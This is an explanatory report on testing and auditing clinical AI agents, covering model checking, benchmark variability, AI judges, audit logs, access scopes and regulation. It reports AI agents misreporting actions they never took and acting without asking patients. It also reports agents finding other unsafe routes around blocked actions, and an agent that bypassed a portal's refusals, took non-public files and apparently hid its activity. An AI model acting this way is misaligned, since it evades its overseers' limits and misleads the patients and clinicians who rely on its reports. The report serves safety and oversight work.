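Anyone who opens the record over the next month sees aspirin crossed out but still listed. The entry for apixaban reads "On hold until 12 June. Proposed by the discharge agent, changed and approved by Dr Shah on 5 June." A line above the list gives the next step: "Apixaban: a doctor must decide on 12 June whether to restart. The agent will not restart it." The notice's second sentence is there because a colleague could easily assume that software which paused a medicine will also resume it.

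Dr Shah is on leave on Friday 12 June. At 8:30 that morning, the software sends the decision and the hospital's letter to Dr Lind, the duty doctor, and prompts him to accept the decision. If he hasn't accepted it by 11:00, the software alerts the medical director and the reception desk, so that someone there can go and find a doctor. It does not message Dr Shah at home. On Monday she reads in her summary that Dr Lind spoke to the patient and restarted apixaban. If the task had gone only to her inbox, the patient could have gone without the drug all weekend.

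This arrangement depends on an accurate rota. If Dr Lind has swapped shifts with a colleague and nobody has updated the rota, two and a half hours pass before anyone else hears about the patient. A receptionist could prevent this by checking on Thursday afternoon that every task due on Friday is assigned to someone who will be working that day.

It also depends on Dr Shah noticing the error. If she had mistakenly approved the removal of apixaban, there would be no task on 12 June, and every later screen would accurately show the drug as removed with her approval. For a few dangerous drugs, the clinic could ask a pharmacist to compare each removal with the hospital's letter by the end of the next working day. In this case, the pharmacist would read the letter on Monday 8 June, four days before the patient was due to restart the drug.

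## Testing for surprises before release

The screens in Dr Shah's clinic dealt with misunderstandings that somebody had foreseen, such as the belief that software that pauses a drug will also restart it. A clinic can look for unforeseen ones by comparing what the software can do with what clinicians believe it can do, before any patient depends on it.

Someone has to ask clinicians what they expect the software to do and compare their answers with a list of its actions and their triggers. Concrete questions such as "What happens to this draft if you don't open it by tomorrow evening?" will reveal more than general ones such as "Do you understand how the tool works?" Each clinician should answer alone, before anyone explains the right answer. The clinic then runs the same case in a test copy of the record, and any difference between the answers and the result is a possible surprise.

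This takes an afternoon or two and needs no special skills. But it covers only the cases someone thought to ask about, and in software with timers, status settings and several users, the same events can happen in many orders.

### Searching every order of events

A computer can systematically search the possible orders of events. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, showed how to do this with model checking, a technique engineers already used on hardware and communication protocols. The analyst describes the system as a set of states and the events that move it between them, then writes a simpler description of the same kind to represent the user's mental model. A program feeds the same events to both descriptions, in every possible order, until they conflict or there are no states left to explore. If it finds a conflict,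 it prints the sequence of events that led there.

The search is practical because the descriptions leave out most of the detail. To study how an autopilot levels off, the analyst needs to know whether the aircraft is near its target altitude, but not the altitude itself. A plausible mental model based on the training material is enough, even if it doesn't belong to any particular pilot, because the aim is to find designs that could mislead people.

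Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. On the MD-88 airliner, a pilot sets a target altitude and arms a "capture" function, which should stop the climb there. Near the target, the autopilot enters a levelling-off mode by itself and disarms the capture function, because the new mode is now supposed to stop the climb. If the pilot then adjusts the rate of climb, the autopilot leaves the levelling-off mode with the capture function still disarmed, so it no longer stops the climb at the target altitude.

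One captain, climbing to 5,000 feet, adjusted the climb rate a tenth of a second after the autopilot had changed mode. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft climbed past that altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable to this was a small display window that had changed from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby described the autopilot by its current climb mode and whether capture was armed. The pilot's mental model included only whether the pilot believed the climb was limited. The two agree if the pilot believes the climb is limited exactly when capture is armed or the aircraft is levelling off. The program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks this rule: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft approaches the target altitude, and the pilot changes the rate of climb.

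Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby put their repair into the model, the program found a new disagreement, because the button for holding the current altitude now disarmed capture when the pilot did not expect it to. Rushby repaired that, and the program found another, in which a second press of the capture button during levelling-off led the pilot to believe that capture was cancelled, but the aircraft went on levelling off. After one more change, the program explored all seven states the system could reach and found no disagreement.

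These extra discoveries are the best argument for the method, since people who check a repair by hand tend to focus on the problem they just fixed. But the example is a demonstration on a tiny model. Rushby already knew about the original surprise and did not know whether the description matched the real autopilot, so the result doesn't indicate how many unknown surprises the method would find in a working product.

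### A renewal draft that doesn't wait

Suppose a clinic's software drafts repeat prescriptions. The clinicians believe that every draft waits until they approve or delete it. In fact, the software sends a draft to the pharmacy after 24 hours if the clinician's status is "away". Their mental model has three states (waiting, sent and deleted), while the software has five:

| State of the software | What the doctor believes | What can happen next |
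|---|---|---|
| 1. Waiting, under 24 hours old, doctor in | Waiting | She approves it (4), deletes it (5) or goes away (2), or it turns 24 hours old (3) |
| 2. Waiting, under 24 hours old, doctor away | Waiting | She returns (1), or it turns 24 hours old (4) |
| 3. Waiting, at least 24 hours old, doctor in | Waiting | She approves it (4), deletes it (5) or goes away (4) |
| 4. Sent | Sent if she approved it, otherwise waiting | Nothing |
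| 5. Deleted | Deleted | Nothing |

There is no state for an old draft that waits while the doctor is away, because the software sends it at once.

Following the numbers gives two routes to a disagreement. In the first (1, 2, 4), the doctor goes on leave and the draft turns 24 hours old. In the second (1, 3, 4), she is at work but leaves a draft for more than a day, then sets her status to "away" for lunch, and the draft goes to the pharmacy immediately. Whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of holidays, and may have meant 24 hours of absence rather than a draft 24 hours old. A search of every route finds the lunch problem even if nobody anticipated it.

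A person can work through this example on paper. Twenty on/off settings, however, give more than a million combinations, which is too many for a person to check but, according to Rushby, routine for the software.

The clinic could fix the software by removing the timer. The clinicians' belief would then be correct without any training, but a patient might run out of tablets while the doctor was on holiday. To prevent that, the software could pass old drafts to a covering doctor. Like the repairs to the autopilot, this would create a new mismatch, because the first doctor would still believe that a draft was waiting after the covering doctor had approved it. This surprise is milder, since a doctor has reviewed the prescription, and a line in the first doctor's summary when she returns would correct her belief.

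Alternatively, the clinic could leave the software alone and teach clinicians the rule. If they all learned it, the search would find no disagreement. But each of them would have to track the age of every draft and remember it whenever they changed their status.

Rushby tested forgetfulness by adding an event that reverses what the pilot believes. A light showing whether capture was armed solved the problem if the pilot looked at it before every action. A similar label on each draft might help the doctor leaving for lunch, but not the one already on holiday when the software acts, so changing the software is the better fix here. Correcting the clinician's belief makes more sense when the clinic can't change the software, or when clinicians will be present and looking at the relevant screen.

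For the forgetful pilot, Rushby required the two descriptions to agree only after the pilot's own actions, because a wrong belief matters most when someone acts on it. A clinic should require the two descriptions to agree after every event, including the passage of time, because its software can affect a patient while nobody is using it.

### What model checking can't do for language models

The renewal software has five states, but a language model can write any message and combine its tools in ways that nobody has listed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour in agents built on language models. The agents' plans are partly random and may have no fixed end, so a search can't cover all of them. Writing down the requirements is also difficult. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of language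 models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A search based on a wrong description can give false reassurance by finding no errors.

The ordinary software around the language model is easier to check, because its permissions, timers and approval steps have a limited number of states. An analyst can assume that the model may request any action it has access to, at any moment. Rushby's descriptions were deliberately loose in the same way. If a description that allows everything the real system can do and more never breaks a rule of this kind, the real system won't break it either. Such a check could show that no message leaves the clinic without a doctor's approval, whatever the model writes. It couldn't show that the message is right or that an order has the correct dose, and it may raise false alarms about sequences that would never occur.

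Another option is to check each action as the agent works and block the unsafe ones. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most mature approach, but they also describe a test of it on customer-service tasks. The checks blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and it was outside medicine, but it gives clinics a reason to test what an agent does after the software refuses an order.

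### Running the same task several times

A single successful test gives little assurance about an agent that may act differently next time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Same Patient, Different Order* by giving agents the same tasks five times and comparing the orders they produced.

The tasks came from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a simulated record system built from the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients. Two physicians wrote its 300 tasks, half of which only require looking something up. The others may require a change to the record, such as ordering potassium if the latest result is low. The benchmark gives an agent one attempt at each task, on the grounds that a single wrong action can matter in medicine. The same concern is a good reason to run each task more than once, because one attempt can't show whether the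 agent would act the same way again.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used 50 tasks that could involve an order or an entry in the record. They ran each task five times with each of two models at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model picks something other than its most likely next word. If a model gives one word an 80 per cent chance and another 20 per cent at temperature 1, the second word's chance falls to about 12 per cent at 0.7 and to less than one in a trillion at 0.05. One different word early in a task can lead to a different search, and then to a different order.

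The models had about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The table counts groups of five identical runs, and leaves out groups in which the agent never produced an order:

| | 4 billion, temperature 0.05 | 4 billion, temperature 0.7 | 8 billion, temperature 0.05 | 8 billion, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
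| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, dose or analyte | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

For the larger model at temperature 0.7, all 43 groups varied. One task was to record a blood pressure of 118/77. In one run the agent entered the whole reading under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. In another it entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and in a third it entered 77 under that code. In a magnesium task, the agent ordered a gram of magnesium in one run but recorded an observation in another.

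In the 26 groups where the order appeared only sometimes, 72 runs produced no order, and in 61 of those the agent ended by reporting that it had finished. Some of these runs were right to place no order, since a few types of task call for one only if a result is abnormal or out of date. For those tasks, the runs that did place an order may have been the wrong ones.

The benchmark's score often hid the variation. In 22 of the 43 groups, all five runs received the same failing score even though their orders differed. No group had five passing runs whose orders differed in clinical content, so the study gives no evidence that the agents succeeded in inconsistent ways. Both models were small and had been compressed to run on an ordinary graphics card, so the results give no rate for leading models.

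*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve stronger models in May on 100 longer tasks adapted from real consultations. The best, GPT-5.5, completed 46 per cent of tasks on a single attempt but only 28 per cent on all three attempts. The results show that inconsistency was not confined to very small models, although newer models have since appeared and the benchmark compared whether attempts succeeded, not the orders placed.

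Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical text every time when their computer handled one request at a time, but not always when it handled several together, as a hospital's server would. The differences they found were in the wording, not the recommended action.

A clinic that repeats tests should compare the patient, drug, code, dose and destination of each order, and ignore differences in phrasing. Five runs are enough to expose frequent variation but will often miss rarer problems. If an agent omits an order one time in ten, five runs have only a 41 per cent chance of including an omission, and a 95 per cent chance requires 29 runs. Repeating a test that many times makes sense for a blood thinner order, but not for every appointment reminder.

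### Simulators that report success too easily

MedAgentBench lets an agent read from its record server but never sends the agent's orders to the server. Instead, the simulator checks that each order is in a readable format and returns a success message to the agent. Jiang and colleagues did this to avoid restarting the server after every task, since each restart takes about 90 seconds.

Bellibatlu and colleagues checked what the server would have done by sending the same order to two addresses that the agents had used. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other with an error message. In the benchmark, the agent would have received a report of success both times, so it would have had no reason to try again after the rejection. Clinicians in Spokane had the same problem when the screen confirmed orders that had gone to the unknown queue without anyone receiving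 them.

A hospital should therefore ask a vendor whether its test system really carries out each change, and whether the tester then reads the record to confirm it. PhysicianBench does both for orders. A common failure in its tests was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order, which MedAgentBench's false confirmations would not explain. A doctor who read only the note would expect a test or prescription that the agent had never ordered.

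A program that does nothing can also score too well on a benchmark. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) ran a program that finished every task immediately without looking at the record. It passed 41.7 per cent of 600 tasks from the first two versions of MedAgentBench, because many patients needed no intervention. In a corrected version, it passed 8.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 passed 77 per cent of the tasks that required an action and 93 per cent of the 45 that required none. A clinic should ask for these two figures separately, because failures to act and unnecessary actions cause different surprises.

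### Using AI judges to find unsafe actions

Nobody can read thousands of test runs closely, so developers often have a second language model judge them. Ghafouri (2026) tested six such judges in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* Ghafouri took correct MedAgentBench runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one deliberate error, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. The judges assessed the correct and faulty versions separately.

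The judges' performance depended most on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs and could not recognise errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full run, including the agent's actions and what the record system returned, they flagged faulty runs at a rate 75 percentage points higher than correct ones. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their performance overall, and made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a clinical value.

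The study also compared the judges with the benchmark's own grader, which knows the right answers, and with a checker that applied fixed rules to the record. These are the percentages of errors that each method found:

| Error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an order that it never placed | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Skips a required laboratory check | 0 | 100 | 95 |
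| Misreports a value from the record | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Uses the wrong code | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All eight types of error | 91 | 71 | 87 |

Together, the rule-based checker and a majority of the judges found 97 per cent of the errors. A hospital should use both, because they miss different errors. Using a judge adapted for medicine does not remove the need for both. MedGemma, one such model, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

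The 97 per cent figure probably overstates how well the combination works. Ghafouri planted the errors one at a time in short simulated tasks. The correct runs were chosen from those the checker already passed, so the comparison can't show how often the checker raises false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal when errors are rare. If one run in a hundred contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real.

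A judge that checks only for unsafe actions would have approved the potassium message. To check for surprises, it would also need a description of what clinicians expect the software to do.

### Agents that report actions they never took

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) found that some agents falsely told patients they had booked an appointment or requested a refill. The Amazon researchers tested ten models in 1,200 scenarios each. A second language model played the patient, and the agent had 15 tools for tasks such as booking visits and renewing prescriptions. Two AI judges saw the whole exchange, including every use of a tool.

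The false reports came mainly from two weaker models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-235B. The leading models never reported a task as done without using the corresponding tool, but they made subtler mistakes. Some agents built on Claude models repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on 2 July when they had booked it for 3 July. Checking that the agent had used the booking tool would have missed this error, so a tester has to compare what the agent said with the saved appointment.

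Weaker agents also took actions without asking first. One simulated patient replied, "Wait, did you actually send that?" The study gives no separate rate for such surprises, and a simulated patient's reaction can't show how a person would feel. Clinicians rated a sample of 75 conversations, and their scores were usually within one point of the judges' on a five-point scale, which gives the judges' scores some support.

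For a clinic, a false report of success is worse than an obvious failure, because a patient who hears that a failed booking succeeded will wait for an appointment that doesn't exist when they could have phoned the reception desk.

### A simulation with clinicians

None of these tests shows whether clinicians will notice what the software does. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with computer simulation to find, early in design, problems in how pilots and automation interact. A clinic can likewise use the disagreements it has found to choose scenarios to test with real people. The proposed protocol below adapts the cockpit experiments in which researchers changed something and watched whether pilots noticed. Nobody has validated it in clinics.

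1. Set up a test copy of the record with fictitious patients and no connection to real pharmacies or inboxes. Its clock must be adjustable, so that a 24-hour rule can take effect within a session.
2. Recruit clinicians who will use the software, including a locum and someone who works part-time. Leave out anyone who helped to configure it, and give the rest only the training they would normally get.
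3. Prepare about six scenarios. In some, the software should do what clinicians expect. In others, it should take an unexpected action or fail to take an expected one.
4. Pause before the software acts and ask, "What will it do next if you do nothing, and when?" Write down the answer without correcting it.
5. Let the software act while the clinician continues with ordinary work, such as answering messages and taking a phone call.
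6. Record whether the clinician notices, how long it takes, what gave the action away, and whether it was still possible to stop or correct it.
7. Reveal every action at the end, and ask the clinician to explain any that came as a surprise.

The question in step 4 may itself put people on their guard. Half of the clinicians should therefore go through each scenario without it, and the clinic should use their results to judge how often people notice. The other half show what clinicians believe. In that half, each prediction and what followed it point to a different remedy:

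| | Noticed in time | Noticed too late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the action | No change needed | Improve the notice, or require approval |
| Did not predict it | Correct the belief, or change the software | Change the software before release |

Someone who never notices has no detection delay to record, so an average delay leaves that person out and makes detection look faster than it was. Suppose four of six clinicians notice a renewal after 2, 5, 9 and 20 minutes, and the other two still haven't noticed when the session ends at 40 minutes. The clinic should report both that the four took an average of 9 minutes and that a third of the group did not notice within 40 minutes.

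A poor result is stronger evidence than a good one. People who know they are being tested probably watch the software more closely than they would on a busy afternoon, so if they miss an action in the simulation, they are likely to miss it at work too. The groups will also be small. Even if all 12 clinicians in a test predict an action correctly, as many as 22 per cent of all clinicians could still get it wrong, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Moving the clock forward can show that nobody expects a draft to go out overnight, but it can't show how many days would pass before someone found that it had.

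Before it sees any test results, the clinic should decide which ones would stop the release, because a manager who has already announced a launch date will be tempted to excuse bad results. If the clinic changes the software after a poor result, it should retest with new participants, since the first group now knows what to look for. It should also repeat the relevant tests whenever the vendor replaces the language model or someone changes a timer or a permission, even if the screens look the same.

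## Recording actions so that each can be traced

Even careful testing will miss some surprises. When one happens, the people involved may not know what the software did, so the best evidence is usually the audit log, which records each action, who or what took it, when, under whose authority, and which patient's data it involved.

Electronic health records already keep audit logs, but Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that these don't capture the use of AI models. They propose MedLog, a format with one entry for each time a model runs. The nine fields in each entry cover the time and identifiers, the model and its version, who or what called it, the patient, the input, the model's intermediate steps, the output, what happened afterwards, and any feedback from users. They tried MedLog with four systems in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States,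 and showed that such logging is practical. But these systems predicted events or extracted information for reports, so the trials don't show how well people could use the logs to explain an AI agent's actions.

### What the log should contain

After a surprise, an investigator needs to know which agent acted and in which version, for which patient, under whose authority, and on what data. The log should also contain exactly what the agent sent, how the record system replied, whom the software notified, and whether anyone reviewed the action. For the potassium message, a good entry might look like this:

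| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and time | Sent a message to a patient, Tuesday 9 June 2026, 18:00:04 |
| Agent and version | Inbox tool 4.3, language model of 12 May, instructions version 17 |
| Patient | 20417 |
| Authority | Rule 12, "send routine results after 48 hours", which the practice manager switched on on 3 February. No clinician approved this message |
| Trigger | Result unanswered for 48 hours |
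| Data | Potassium result of 7 June, 5.4 mmol/L; medication list version 41, read on 7 June at 14:12 |
| Request | Full text of the message and of the request to the record system |
| Reply | "Created", message number 88213, 18:00:05 |
| Notified | The patient. No member of staff |
| Reviewed | No |

The record of each action has to identify the versions of the language model and its instructions, as well as the version of the product, because a vendor can change the model or the instructions without changing the product's name.

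The authority field is useful only if the clinic also logged the decision to switch on the rule. The VA could not produce that kind of record for the unknown queue. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, part of a widely used standard for health data, lists changes to settings and policy rules among the events that systems should log.

The data field shows that the tool wrote its draft on Sunday and sent it on Tuesday. If a colleague had started the patient on a potassium-raising drug on Monday, the message would have relied on an outdated medication list. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes this kind of failure, in which an agent acts on data that have changed since it last checked. But the guide's table of controls lists only summary logging for data reads, and a summary might not show which version of the list the tool had read.

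The doctor found the message on Thursday morning. The software should record this in a new entry linked to Tuesday's, and leave Tuesday's entry unchanged, because an investigator needs to see that nobody had reviewed the message when it was sent.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

If the clinic had connected the inbox tool through the doctor's login, the log would show that she sent the message at 18:00:04 on Tuesday. When she told the practice manager on Thursday that she hadn't written it, the clinic's records would contradict her.

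If an AI tool shares a clinician's login, an investigator might recognize the tool's actions because they occurred after she had left the building, or because her account sent nine messages in a second. But if the tool acted while she was answering other messages, its entries might look exactly like hers. A clinician who made a mistake could also blame the software, and the clinic would have no way to check.

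Sharing a login causes other problems. The tool can do anything the doctor can, including prescribing. The clinic can't shut it off without locking her out. When she leaves, closing her account may stop the tool without warning, and keeping the account open would repeat the Ontario hospital's mistake of leaving a former physician with access.

Such arrangements may be common. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that 35 per cent of the organisations in the survey that Imprivata commissioned ran agents under clinicians' delegated identities. Another 46 per cent used a mixture of these and service accounts, which belong to software, and only 16 per cent relied on service accounts alone. The figures don't show how many of the organisations' logs distinguished the agent from the clinician. A system with delegated identities can make that distinction if it records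 both the agent and the clinician.

Delegation is reasonable for two reasons. An agent working for a particular doctor may have access only to the patients she can see, whereas a careless hospital might give a service account access to everyone. Delegation also ties the work to a licensed person. The hospital can have both advantages if the agent has its own identity and each log entry names both the agent and the person it is acting for. Noori and colleagues similarly require the log to identify the process that called the model, and recommend adding the people behind it when possible.

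### AuditEvent and Provenance

FHIR, the standard to which *Resource AuditEvent* belongs, defines common formats for health data so that different systems can exchange the data. HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, calls these formats "resources". Test results and prescriptions, for example, each have their own resource. Two others, AuditEvent and Provenance, help people trace what happened.

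An AuditEvent records who did what, where, when and why. In FHIR, an "agent" is anyone or anything involved in an event, including a doctor, and not specifically an AI agent. For the potassium message, the AuditEvent could list the inbox tool as the agent that started the event and the doctor as the agent in whose name the message went out. It could also identify the patient and point to the 48-hour rule, the message, and the version of each record the tool used.

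Most of this is optional, however. HL7 requires only the type of event, the time of recording, at least one participant, and the system that reported it. An entry can therefore be valid without naming the patient, the rule or the result. A vendor may truthfully say that its product supports AuditEvent even if the entries contain too little information to investigate an action, so a hospital should ask to see the entry for a real action in a test system.

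A Provenance resource describes how a piece of information came to be in its current state. The application that creates or changes the information prepares it, while the system that receives the request often writes the AuditEvent. For the potassium message, the process might go like this:

1. The inbox tool asks the record system to save and send the message.
2. The record system does so and writes an AuditEvent.
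3. The tool adds a Provenance resource that links the message to the tool, the 48-hour rule and the potassium result.

If the record system had refused the request, an AuditEvent would record the failure, but there would be no Provenance because there would be no message to describe. An investigator looking for failed bookings therefore needs the AuditEvents.

If the third step fails, the message exists with no record of its origin. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide to marking data that AI has produced or changed, suggests putting the information and its Provenance into one transaction, so that the system saves both or neither. The guide would also let someone trace an AI system's output back to the prompt that produced it. However, HL7 has not yet published a final version, so hospitals can't assume that their vendors follow it.

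HL7 expects several systems to log the same event, which is useful for finding errors. If the inbox tool has logged 40 sent messages and the record system only 39, either a message is missing or one of the logs is wrong.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A log helps people explain a surprise afterwards, but access limits can make some surprises impossible. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. SMART on FHIR is a common way to enforce this in health records, and it works roughly as follows:

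1. The hospital registers the agent under its own identity and decides which permissions, called scopes, it may have. The scope `patient/Observation.rs`, for example, lets it read and search one patient's observations, which include test results.
2. When the agent has work to do, it proves its identity and asks for the scopes it needs.
3. An authorisation server gives it an access token, a digital pass that carries those scopes and expires after a set time.
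4. The agent sends the token with each request, and the record system refuses anything that the token doesn't cover.

The hospital should log the token's use as well. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* includes a template for doing this in an AuditEvent.

Without permission to create orders, the inbox tool could not have created the one that appeared beneath a reply and that the doctor approved without reading. Withholding that permission is a better safeguard than asking her to read more carefully, because it works just as well when she is tired.

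Scopes would not necessarily have stopped the potassium message. The tool needed permission to send replies that doctors had approved, and the same permission covered replies that nobody had approved. Scopes mostly distinguish types of data and operations such as reading or creating, so they can't allow good messages while blocking bad ones. FHIR also uses the same resource for proposed and active prescriptions, so an agent that can create a proposed prescription may be able to create an active one unless the record system checks for this.

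The clinic could solve much of the problem by letting the tool save drafts but not send them. The record system would send a draft only after a doctor approved it. The practice manager could not then have turned on automatic sending just by changing a timer. Someone would also have had to give the tool permission to send, and that person might have asked whether the doctors knew. This wouldn't prevent a doctor from approving a bad draft.

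Limits on access can also be too tight. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* sensibly argues that software for routing messages does not need a patient's full record. But a tool that drafts advice about potassium needs the medication list, because without it the tool might miss the drug that caused the high result. A missing permission can also surprise clinicians if it makes a task fail and nobody tells them.

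An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. Brinsa describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines in Australia in June 2026. When a government statistics portal repeatedly refused its requests, the agent found another way in, retrieved non-public files and, according to the agency, wrote records to an internal server. Officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data. Bettelheim, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, adds that the agent appeared to try to hide its activity.

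Nobody had told this agent to break in. A hospital should log refusals, since a series of them may be the first sign that an agent is attempting something outside its task. The agent also must not be able to edit the log. In MedLog, systems can add entries through a dedicated connection but can't use it to read or change existing ones, and HL7 says servers generally should not accept requests to change or delete AuditEvents.

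### Keeping the exact request and reply

When ordinary software does something odd, an engineer can often reproduce it by repeating the conditions. This is less reliable with a language model, which may produce a different clinical order when someone reruns the same task. In the San Diego trial of MedLog, a language model helped to report whether sepsis care had met a national quality measure. The hospital ran each question several times and took the majority answer. On average, pairs of answers agreed 95 per cent of the time. But when the model had to decide whether a note showed that a patient had already left hospital, at least one answer differed from the others for 37 per cent of patients.

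By the time an investigation starts, the patient's record will have changed, and the vendor may have replaced the model. If rerunning the agent produces a harmless message, that doesn't show that the original was harmless. The clinic therefore has to store what the agent sent.

Each log entry also needs the record system's reply, because agents sometimes report actions they never took. Suppose the inbox tool displays the message "Repeat potassium booked for 23 June" to the doctor. The stored request shows that the tool tried to book an appointment at a clinic that closed last year, and the reply shows that the record system rejected the request. Without the request and reply, the investigator would have only the tool's message and an empty appointment calendar, and might conclude that someone had cancelled the test.

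Even a genuine success message may not mean that anyone received the request. In Spokane, a log of the record system's replies would have shown thousands of successes for orders that nobody received. For important actions, the log should also record whether the pharmacy, laboratory or clinic received the request. Noori and colleagues include a field for what happened after the model's output, which systems can fill in later, but they acknowledge that the relevant data may be somewhere else.

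When an agent works in several stages, keeping the result of each one helps to trace its actions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, which turns a recorded consultation into updates to the patient's record. Hyperscribe transcribes the audio, picks out instructions, fills in their details, and converts them into commands. When audit logging is on, it keeps the prompts, responses, timing and model settings from every stage.

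One clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced such errors to a prompt that was vague about who was speaking, used in the stage that extracts instructions from the transcript. After they rewrote the prompt and changed the transcription service, such complaints became rarer. This is useful evidence from real clinical work, though several of the researchers work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, and the feedback came from early adopters. The team also lists an issue in which data crossed from one patient to another, and its cause remains unclear despite the detailed logs.

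### What logs can't do

A log is useful only if someone reads it. In the Swiss trial, MedLog collected 223,840 entries for 212 intensive care patients, more than a thousand per patient. No clinician could read all of these, so a hospital has to decide in advance what to search for. In the potassium case, a daily search for messages sent to patients without a clinician's approval would have found the first one within a day, months before the doctor came across hers.

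Software can run such searches and act on the results. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests automatically pausing an inbox agent if an unusual share of its messages goes to an unexpected destination. This would catch a sudden fault, but not a rule that someone configured to send a few messages every evening.

Clinicians usually can't search the log. HL7 intends AuditEvents for administrators who handle security, privacy and records, and suggests giving other people reports based on them. So the doctor who found the potassium message needs someone to ask, and that person should be able to answer the same day.

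If a tool never sent a request to book a test, there is no failed request to search for. To find the omission, the clinic has to compare two lists, such as notes that mention a repeat test and test orders. Logging the software's decisions not to act also helps, although it adds still more entries.

Logs also hold sensitive information. A stored prompt may contain much of a patient's history, and the entries show how clinicians work, which a manager could use to monitor them. Noori and colleagues recommend giving logs the same protections as health records, and suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies. The references should point to a particular version of each item. Otherwise an investigator who follows a link to the medication list will see the current list instead of the one the agent read.

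Keeping records for longer increases the damage a breach could do, but deleting them early may destroy evidence before anyone knows that they need it. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping summaries for a long time and detailed traces for a shorter time. For actions such as orders and messages to patients, a hospital should probably keep the exact request and reply alongside the summary, because they take up little space and rerunning the system later can't replace them.

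A log may include the agent's explanation of its action, but the explanation may be wrong. A language model produces its reasons as text, just as it produces a message, so a plausible reason doesn't prove that the model acted on it. Suppose the inbox tool's log gives "mild elevation, no urgent risk" as the reason for sending the potassium message. The tool actually sent the message because a timer expired, and would have sent it whatever the explanation.

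Stored inputs from many cases can reveal causes that a single explanation would miss. The Swiss hospital's AI system estimated the risk that a patient's circulation or breathing would fail. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, its average estimate was 0.18 when the latest laboratory measurement was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The low scores apparently reflected old data, though a clinician might have found them reassuring. The developers had looked for this effect before release and found only a minor one, partly because their test left out the cases with missing measurements.

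### What the law requires

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule (45 CFR 164.312) requires hospitals to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It also requires a unique name or number for each user, and allows access only to people and software programs with access rights. A login shared by a doctor and an agent is hard to reconcile with these requirements, because the identifier no longer shows which of them acted. A related provision, 45 CFR 164.308, requires hospitals to regularly review records such as audit logs.

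The rule does not list the fields that a log must contain, and it has no provisions on prompts or model versions. A hospital could therefore meet the requirement for audit controls and still be unable to explain what an agent did. The US health department proposed a major revision of the rule in January 2025, so hospitals should check the current text.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about AI, but its duties on logging and human oversight cover only systems it classes as "high-risk" and do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices in the August 2028 group. An agent that only books appointments may not be high-risk,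 but one that interprets blood results may count as a medical device, depending on its intended purpose.

Four articles matter most for tracing and supervising an agent:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the official text, which asks for events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. It sets out minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so clinical software has no equivalent list.
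- Article 14 covers human oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The text that activeMind.legal reproduces also says that they should be able to override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.
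- Article 19 requires providers, usually the vendors, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows.
- Article 26 applies to organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises their duties, which include competent human oversight, monitoring, and keeping logs for at least six months.

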